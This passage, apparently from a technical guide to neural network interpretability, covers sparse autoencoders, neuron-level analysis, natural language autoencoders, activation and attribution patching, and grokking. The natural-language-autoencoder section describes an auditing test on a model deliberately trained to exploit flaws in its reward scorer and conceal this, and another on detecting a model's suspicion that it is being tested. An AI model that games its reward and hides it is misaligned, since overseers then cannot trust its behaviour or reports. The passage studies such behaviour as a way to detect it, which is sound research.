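*Splitting* and *absorption* are harder to notice. Suppose "fox" and "caption" are directions at right angles, each present with strength 1. If the SAE uses two separate features, the penalty is 2λ. A single "captioned fox" feature rebuilds the same activations with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. An SAE with room for this feature will tend to use it, and its general "fox" feature is then inactive on captioned foxes, which is called absorption. If the photographs also include captioned badgers, the SAE may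 split the caption between a "captioned fox" and a "captioned badger" feature and have no general caption feature. An inactive feature is therefore not evidence that the information is missing from the layer.

The list also depends on the random seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a paper titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured this for *transcoders*, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of a transformer's feed-forward step from its input. About 30% of the features in a 32,000-feature transcoder had a close match in a second transcoder trained with another seed, compared with about 2% in a million-feature transcoder. The larger transcoder had more matched features in total (22,000 against 9,800), but a feature picked from it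 at random would probably have no close match in a second run.

Simpler methods often do better than SAEs on practical tasks. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAEs did not beat ordinary linear classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a language model answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference between two sets of activations scored 84.5, and doing the same with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may account for part of the gap.

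A more basic doubt is whether a feature is a direction whose strength can vary. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. An SAE would represent the four tasks as one feature at four strengths. Because Hewitt trained the vector to have this effect, the experiment does not show how often directions behave this way in normal use.

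### The case for neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread its early evidence and that SAEs solve a problem most networks do not have. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the example that introduced superposition, a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit seemed to store a car feature across dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

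According to the essay, problems in InceptionV1's design made its late layers look incoherent. Later design improvements, with the same model size and training data, raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to between 99% and 100%. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things.

In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate *poles*. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Much of the remaining variety comes from what Cammarata calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron's job branches out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" and would look unrelated to it without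 this history.

Cammarata describes the Qwen figures as preliminary and acknowledges that they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single function. If "related" is defined broadly, a polysemantic neuron can be classified as having only one function.

The companion paper, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, replaces some of this judgement with measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, the experts. Tigges and colleagues carried out three kinds of test:

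- *Are neurons sparse?* They set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero on every forward pass. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.
- *Do they have few jobs?* They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results. Most neurons had one group, or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect.
- *Are they predictable?* AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions. From a description, a second model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

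The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. A description as vague as "sports" could distinguish text that activates a tennis-score neuron from random text. The simulation is a harder test because it has to predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

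### Replies and independent tests

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the sparsity test on 23 open models. Goodfire's figure leaves out the *shared expert*, a block that processes every token. With it included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. The reply also counts how many neurons each model needs to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is far too many for a person to read one by one.

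That count covers everything the model does on a token, but explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that tracing which parts of a model produce an output takes as few neurons as SAE features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder features and got mixed results. In late layers, over half of all feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred with another seed, and 7,600 of those closely matched a single neuron. Much of what a transcoder reliably finds was therefore already present in the neurons. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but over a broader range of activations, neurons were clearly more polysemantic. In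 a test of 1,500 specific word pairs, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right pair in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did.

The disagreement arises partly because a neuron can be judged either by what activates it or by what it adds to the model. A neuron in a transformer adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

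The argument about neurons also covers only the hidden units of the feed-forward steps, and the residual stream between them has no such units. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need to compress is much greater, but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still take the older view that neurons are polysemantic, and break them into learned features before interpreting the weights. For AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons. From Cammarata's account of InceptionV1, we would expect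 trouble with neurons in old designs like AlexNet, so the finding is weak evidence about newer networks.

There is good evidence that strong activations of neurons in recent language models are worth reading directly. The claim that 90% have a single function is much less secure, because it comes from one company's preliminary audit. By the end of November 2026, inneratom-ai had announced an independent labelling study but had not published it.

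### Natural language autoencoders

Neurons and SAE features both need labels. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) uses text in place of the sparse code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the language model under study:

1. The *verbaliser* receives one activation vector h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
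2. The *reconstructor*, a copy cut off at the layer in question, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild h accurately.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent on ‖h − ĥ‖². The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − ĥ‖² as the basic reward: it writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The researchers report the *fraction of variance explained*,

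FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation vector. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average gives 0.

This reward does not require readable text, and in early experiments some runs produced garbled descriptions while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries of text written by another model, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. Reinforcement learning then raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the descriptions do not seem to carry information in a hidden code.

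Five tests with known answers showed that the descriptions also became more informative during training, although some gains were small. On one classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. The descriptions were useful for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, and the researchers then found training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

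The largest practical test used a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. AI agents with an NLA could work out what the model had been trained to do without access to the training data. Giving agents an SAE did not reliably help. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the flaws, and some of what it wrote may have come from those weights instead of the activation. The activation clearly mattered as well, because an NLA trained on a later layer named individual flaws but never the general idea.

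As with Patchscopes and LatentQA, the main risk is that the model writing the description infers details that the vector does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false statements about the input text, which further training did not reduce. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Statements were more often true when they described the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a single statement was true.

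Readers can check an NLA's statements about the input against the input itself, but they can't check its statements about what the model "believes" in the same way. To test these indirectly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for descriptions suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Such descriptions became more common when the researchers steered the model towards that suspicion, and tended to become rarer when they made the prompts more realistic. This supports using an NLA to compare conditions, but not treating the frequency of these descriptions as a measure of how strongly the model suspects a test.

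Even a good reconstruction can leave out something important to the output. With an FVE of 0.7, the description misses 30% of the variance, and the swaps with the Jacobian lens showed that a small part of the variance can have a large effect.

### Which one to use for a layer

If the developer can already name the property, a probe is more direct. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen without labels detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

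For an open question about the feed-forward step of a recent language model, neurons are the easiest place to start because studying them requires no second network. The analyst should look at both what strongly activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the output, and should not expect to find a neuron for every specific phrase. An SAE is the better choice for the residual stream, and a transcoder for narrow patterns in the feed-forward step. Both can process large numbers of inputs once trained. An analyst who finds an important feature with either method should check that it reappears after training with another seed.

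An NLA is useful for investigating a puzzling response from a language model when nobody has a hypothesis yet. It is too slow for routine monitoring, and reading every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

The fox classifier cannot write text, so this kind of NLA cannot be used on it. Its developer could first sort photographs by each neuron's activation, then train an SAE if no neuron responds specifically to the caption. The recorded positions must include the corner where the caption appears.

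## Testing whether the network uses what a layer encodes

A layer can encode the caption without the network using it there. Suppose the last hidden layer of the fox classifier has two units, h₁ for fox-like fur and h₂ for the caption, and the "fox" score is 4h₁ + 0 · h₂. A probe can read the caption from h₂, but h₂ has no effect on the score. Real layers carry such information because training does not penalise units for encoding it when it is harmless. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while picking out different directions, and the network may use only one of them or none.

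The tests below all change a layer's activations and compare the outputs. They differ mainly in what replaces the original activations.

### Ablation

*Ablation* overwrites an activation with a fixed value. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the activation's average over a dataset. If a unit's activation normally lies between 5 and 6, later layers have never received a zero from it, and the output may change for that reason alone. The average usually disrupts later layers less.

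Ablation also removes everything an activation encodes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in". Its activations encode the landmark, but also that the text is in English and states a location. If ablating a unit makes the model answer incorrectly, losing any of this information could be the reason.

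### Activation patching

*Activation patching* replaces activations with ones from a run on another input, so the developer can choose which piece of information to change:

1. Choose two inputs that differ only in the property of interest. The *clean* input produces the behaviour under study and the *corrupted* input does not. Here, the clean input is a dim photograph of a badger with the caption pasted on, and the corrupted input is the same photograph without it.
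2. Run the network on the clean input and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted input, but overwrite some activations with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean result:

Effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the output, the "fox" score minus the "badger" score, is 4 with the caption and 0 without it. The developer copies one layer's activations at the four caption positions from the run with the caption into the run without it, and the output rises to 3. The effect is (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.75, so these activations are enough to restore three quarters of the caption's influence.

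Effects from different layers cannot be added together. If the same positions give 0.75 in two successive layers, the second result probably reflects the same signal one step later. Copying a whole layer of the fox classifier always gives 1, because the later layers receive no other input. The measure is also unreliable when the clean and corrupted outputs are close, because it then divides by a small number.

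*Denoising* patches activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour. *Noising* patches in the opposite direction, which tests whether the clean activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour. If noising lowers the output from 4 to 1, it removes (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75 of the caption's influence. Denoising and noising can give very different results for the same activations.

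Patching finds only activations that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" shows where the model handles the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian shows where it handles the language. Replacing the caption with a date stamp would show which activations distinguish the agency's name from other printed text.

The result of a patching test also depends on which output is measured. Heimersheim and Nanda most trust the difference between the right and wrong answers' scores. Probabilities can mislead because adding 2 to an answer's score may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the score difference can also rise because the patch lowered the wrong answer's score, so they recommend checking the two scores separately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language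 Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the corruption method could lead to different conclusions.

A patch may carry only part of the information. In a further test by Huang and Chang, patching the activations of a rectangle from a three-object image into a one-object image raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3.

### Removing a probed direction

Patching needs pairs of inputs, which are hard to make for a property such as a word's part of speech. *Amnesic probing* removes the property from the activations instead. If w is a probe's direction, the projection

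h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

sets the activation along w to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeated the step until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label.

*Amnesic Probing* removed information from the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Removing that information did not reduce word accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%, though BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%.

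Removing many directions can damage a layer whatever those directions encode, so amnesic probing needs a control that removes equally many random ones. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and compared the original method with *mean projection*. For each class, this method removes only the direction from the average of all other classes to the average of that class. Word accuracy started at 94.1%:

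| Property removed | Original method | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For the first two properties, the original method did less damage than random removal, so its results are not evidence that BERT uses them. It needed 779 projections to remove grammatical relations from a layer of 768 units, while mean projection needed 41. Removing a property with mean projection always did more damage than random removal. LEACE, a related method that provably removes all linear information about the property, gave similar results.

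The caption has two classes, present and absent, so mean projection removes a single direction. Later layers of the fox classifier are nonlinear, so they might still detect the caption from information that a linear probe cannot use.

### Steering along a direction

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αw

If adding the caption's direction to photographs of badgers raises the "fox" score, the later layers respond to that direction. The developer should compare the result with the effect of random directions of the same length, and keep α within the range that real captions produce, because a large α can change almost any output. Even with a moderate α, the test shows only that the network can respond to the direction, since the addition may activate a pathway that ordinary inputs do not.

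The probe's weights may also be the wrong direction to steer along. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studies probes that predict a number by ordinary least squares, and finds that they can predict well from directions that fail intervention tests. Suppose a layer has two directions at right angles:

- The network uses the first, which has a standard deviation of 1 and deserves a weight of 1.
- It ignores the second, which has a standard deviation of 0.01. By chance, the second has a covariance of 0.001 with the part of the target that the first does not explain.

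Least squares divides covariance by variance, so the second direction gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.0001 = 10. This large weight hardly affects the predictions, because the activation along that direction is tiny, but it makes the probe point almost entirely along a direction that the network ignores. *Ridge regression* penalises large weights, which in effect adds a constant to each variance. With a constant of 0.1, the weights become 0.91 and 0.01. *Pretty Linear Liars* recommends choosing the size of this penalty by how well the probe's direction performs under intervention.

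*Decodability is Not Causality* tested which parts of a truth probe's direction affect the answers of Gemma 2 9B, a language model told to answer factual questions falsely. It split the direction into SAE features and removed some of them. Removing features that ranked highly both for the probe and for their estimated effect on the model changed up to 27% of its true-or-false answers. Removing equally large sets changed 6% when only the probe relied on the features and 1% when they were chosen at random. In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and 4 changed the other way. Removing the features therefore pushed the model towards "false" and did not make it more truthful.

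### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a new forward pass for every component and every pair of inputs. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

Estimated change in output = (a_source − a) · ∂output/∂a

Here a is a component's activation in the run being changed, and a_source is its activation in the other run. Dividing the estimated change by the clean output minus the corrupted output gives an estimate of the normalised effect. Suppose the activation at the caption is 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run, and the gradient in the corrupted run is 1.25. The estimated change is then 2.5, which gives an estimated effect of 0.63. The measured effect is 0.75. The method takes two forward passes and one backward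 pass for all components together (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line, and Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which this hides important components:

- *Saturation*, which affects plain gradients on input features too. If the output is flat around the clean activation, the estimate is 0 even when noising would lower the output a lot. In transformers, this often happens in attention.
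- *Cancellation.* Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers. The true effect is 1. If the estimate of the indirect part is 10% too large, the total comes out as 10 − 9.9 = 0.1.

The improved version handles saturation in attention by recomputing the attention weights exactly. To disrupt cancellation, it repeats the backward pass, setting a different layer's gradient to zero each time.

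Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's errors for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. Most of the error came from nonlinear steps later in the network, so a component's own activation function was a poor guide to its error. They corrected the estimate with a second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. This usually reduced the error, but on one task it raised it from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five steps brought that error down to 18%.

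A correction that is large relative to the original estimate also suggests that the estimate is unreliable. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on this ratio flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much.

A remedy that needs less computation is to measure only a few components exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. Its method shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the median error in a small measured sample. This lowered the average error by up to 26% compared with using the same computation to check the largest estimates.

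Attribution patching is best used to choose which components to test with exact patching. Exact patching will correct any overestimates among them, but a component whose effect is wrongly estimated as near zero will not be chosen, so exact patching will not catch the error.

### Circuits and attribution graphs

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Ordinary patching cannot establish the connections, because a changed activation affects everything after it. *Path patching* lets the change reach only one later component. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Path patching can show that the neuron receives "Nobel" through the head and "Peace" directly. A researcher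 can test the whole circuit by noising everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains.

Testing every connection takes even more computation than testing every component, so researchers often use the gradient estimate for connections too. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak fit between the estimated and measured effects of connections (R² = 0.27).

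An *attribution graph* uses learned features as its components. Researchers replace a language model's feed-forward steps with transcoders, run one prompt, and draw arrows between active features to show how much each earlier one is estimated to contribute to a later one. They then prune the weak arrows and follow the remaining paths from the prompt to the answer. These graphs connect features inside the network, unlike CAGE's graphs, which connect sentences. An attribution graph describes the model with transcoders, so anyone relying on a path should also intervene on its features in the original model.

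### When either of two pathways is enough

Suppose two units, A and B, are each 1 when the caption is present and 0 when it is absent. If either unit is enough for the full effect, the output is 4 · min(1, A + B). If the network needs both, the output is 4 · A · B.

| Change | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, no change | 4 | 4 |
| Remove A | 4 | 0 |
| Remove B | 4 | 0 |
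| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, no change | 0 | 0 |
| Restore A | 4 | 0 |
| Restore B | 4 | 0 |
| Restore both | 4 | 4 |

When either of two units is enough to produce the output, which philosophers call *overdetermination*, removing one at a time misses both, just as covering one of two captions did. Attribution patching in the clean run also misses them, because the gradients there are 0. Restoring each unit separately in the corrupted run reveals both. When the network needs both units, removing either one reveals its role, but restoring either one alone does not. A developer should therefore patch in both directions, then remove all the suspected units together.

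The two single-unit tests can both miss units that the network uses. If the output is 4 · min(1, A · B + C · D), removing any one unit leaves it at 4, and restoring only one leaves it at 0. The developer has to change units in groups, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 possible pairs, before counting larger groups. Starting with large groups, such as all the units at the caption's positions, makes the search manageable.

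In language models, a second pathway may become active only after the first fails. Heimersheim and Nanda describe *backup heads*, attention heads that take over when another head is ablated. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablation would then make a head that contributes 10 to the output seem to contribute only 3.

Overdetermination also means that more than one circuit may explain the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the case in which either unit is enough. A alone, B alone and the pair all reproduce the output when everything else is set to zero, and preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. Switching A on in a run without the caption breaks the tie. The output rises, which a circuit containing only B cannot explain. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions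 will separate the candidates, and until someone finds them, it is accurate to say only that several circuits fit.

### Testing SHAP scores by steering

Attribution methods such as SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, can also score a layer's learned features. In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether such scores predict the results of interventions (*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*). They split the activations of layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into SAE features and trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell positive from negative film reviews. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input (measured from an average baseline) to score each feature's contribution to the probes' outputs.

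For the comparison, the researchers steered 116 features one at a time at the last token. They measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The importance column correlates the sizes of the scores with the sizes of these changes, and the direction column takes their signs into account:

| Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: all three methods (identical) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
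| Linear probe: its own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Small network: SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Small network: integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Small network: gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

After correction for multiple tests, only four values (0.256, 0.279, 0.278 and 0.410) were statistically significant. The attribution scores were therefore a weak guide to which features mattered and no useful guide to the direction in which those features pushed the model. For the small network, the three methods agreed with each other much better (0.42 to 0.80) than with the interventions, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that the methods are right.

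Averaging probably explains why SHAP's scores did not predict direction. The researchers averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activation in those sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference and its sign are mostly due to chance. The probe's weights do not depend on this difference, and they predicted direction best. When the researchers ablated active features in single sentences, SHAP's scores for the same sentence correlated weakly and positively with direction, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the small network.

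The scores also explain the probes rather than GPT-2, the model that the interventions test. A feature can help a probe recognise a positive review without affecting GPT-2's next word. In that case, even an exact explanation of the probe would fail the intervention test.

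## Finding out when a network learned something

Patching and ablation can establish that the finished fox classifier uses the caption, but not when in training it began to. To find that out, the developer has to compare checkpoints:

1. Save checkpoints often enough for several to fall within the change. Many changes come early, so it helps to double the interval each time at the start, as Pythia's developers did for the first 512 steps. Public checkpoints often begin too late. Of the three language models in the main analysis by Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025), in *Triple Phase Transitions*, only one had any from the first billion tokens of training.
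2. Define a measure for the one ability in question. Here, the developer can paste the caption onto badger photographs kept out of training and average the rise in the "fox" score minus the "badger" score. All scores tend to grow during training, so the developer should divide this rise by the typical gap between the scores of foxes and badgers.
3. Evaluate the measure at every checkpoint on the same photographs.
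4. Repeat the training run with several seeds.
5. Apply probes and patching to the checkpoints just before, during and after the change.

The developer should plot each seed separately, because averaging can make sudden learning look gradual. Suppose the measure jumps from 0 to 1 in each of five runs, at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000. The average then rises by 0.2 at a time, which looks gradual even though every run learned suddenly. Barez and colleagues report that abilities in the PolyPythias runs generally appeared at similar stages across seeds, but a few runs differed substantially. The step at which one run learned something is therefore only a reasonable first estimate for another run.

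### Why the total loss hides these changes

Developers already plot the training loss, but it averages over everything the network is learning. If an ability matters for one token in 1,000 and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.5, the average falls by only 0.0045. When a network acquires many such abilities at different times, the small drops add up to a smooth curve. The average can also stay flat while the network gets better on some examples and worse on others.

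A visible bump in the loss curve is also hard to interpret. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* points out that a language model's loss can rise because the model received a batch of gibberish or because it is developing a fundamental new capability.

### Sudden jumps that come from the score

A measure for a single ability can mislead in the opposite direction and show a jump where learning was gradual. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the network gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent. The probability that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰:

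| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.8 to 0.99, exact match rises from 0.11 to 0.90. A network that gets half of the tokens right will usually get no exact matches on a test with 100 questions.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of metric explains most reports of abilities that appear suddenly as language models get larger. GPT-3 models of increasing size seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly when the answers had four or five digits. When the researchers counted wrong digits in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a large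 collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that counts each answer as either right or wrong.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, replies that counting wrong digits gives better scores to answers that look like the right one, even if the arithmetic is no better. If the right answer is 2000, 3000 has one wrong digit and 1999 has four. The survey also questions the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps in BIG-Bench, because four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below its threshold for a jump.

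Some sudden changes also remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, all three models stayed at the 25% expected from guessing until their training loss fell to about 2.2. The probability they gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, began to improve at the same point. Performance then climbed gradually, so this is evidence of a delayed start rather than a jump.

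Another continuous measure in that study, the Brier score, had begun to improve earlier. It sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. A model that puts all its probability on one of four options, chosen at random, averages 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers.

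*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time during training. Exact-match scoring cannot explain these changes, but it creates apparent jumps often enough that anyone who sees a jump should first rule it out as the cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends switching to a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for an internal measure that changes before the jump.

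### Grokking on modular addition

*Grokking* is when a network fits its training examples and only much later generalises to new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied it in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but took around 10,000 *epochs* (passes through the training data) to generalise. The same happened with all five random seeds.

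The researchers worked out how the finished network adds. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles, and going past 112 means going round again. The score for a candidate answer c is approximately

Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where the sum runs over five values of k, the *key frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine is 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency would not be enough. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998, but over all five frequencies with equal weights, it scores only 1.4 out of 5.

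To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any key frequency raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. They then applied the same two kinds of ablation to earlier checkpoints:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain. It falls as the general solution forms.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when all the key frequencies are missing. It rises when the network begins to rely on the general solution even for pairs it has memorised.

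These are *progress measures*, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms and can change before the behaviour does. They divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
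| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

So the general solution formed over 8,000 epochs in which neither the training loss nor the test loss changed. Test accuracy jumped only when the network lost its memorised answers, which had still been interfering with its output on new pairs.

The shift seems to come from *weight decay*, which continually shrinks the weights during training. The general solution reaches a low loss with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights, the networks did not grok. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes three stages, with weight decay removing the frequencies that the final solution does not use. Barez and colleagues mention a stronger test by Varma and colleagues, who used the idea that two solutions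 compete to predict that a network which has generalised can go back to memorising if training continues on too few examples. They then observed this.

Nanda and colleagues could compute their progress measures only after finding the key frequencies in the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come. Progress measures are also specific to the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a measure suited to modular addition was not the right one for multiplication. Language models are usually trained on far more data, with much less repetition, so the timings from these networks don't apply to them.

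Other networks can also form a mechanism before their behaviour improves. Barez and colleagues describe a language model, trained to fill in missing words, whose attention to grammatical relations appeared before its accuracy on a grammar test improved. Suppressing that attention delayed the improvement.

### Induction heads

An *induction head* is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", the head finds the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of the token that followed it. In an ordinary transformer this takes two layers. A head in the first layer records at each position which token came before, and the induction head in the second uses that record to find the position just after the earlier "Mrs" and copy its token.

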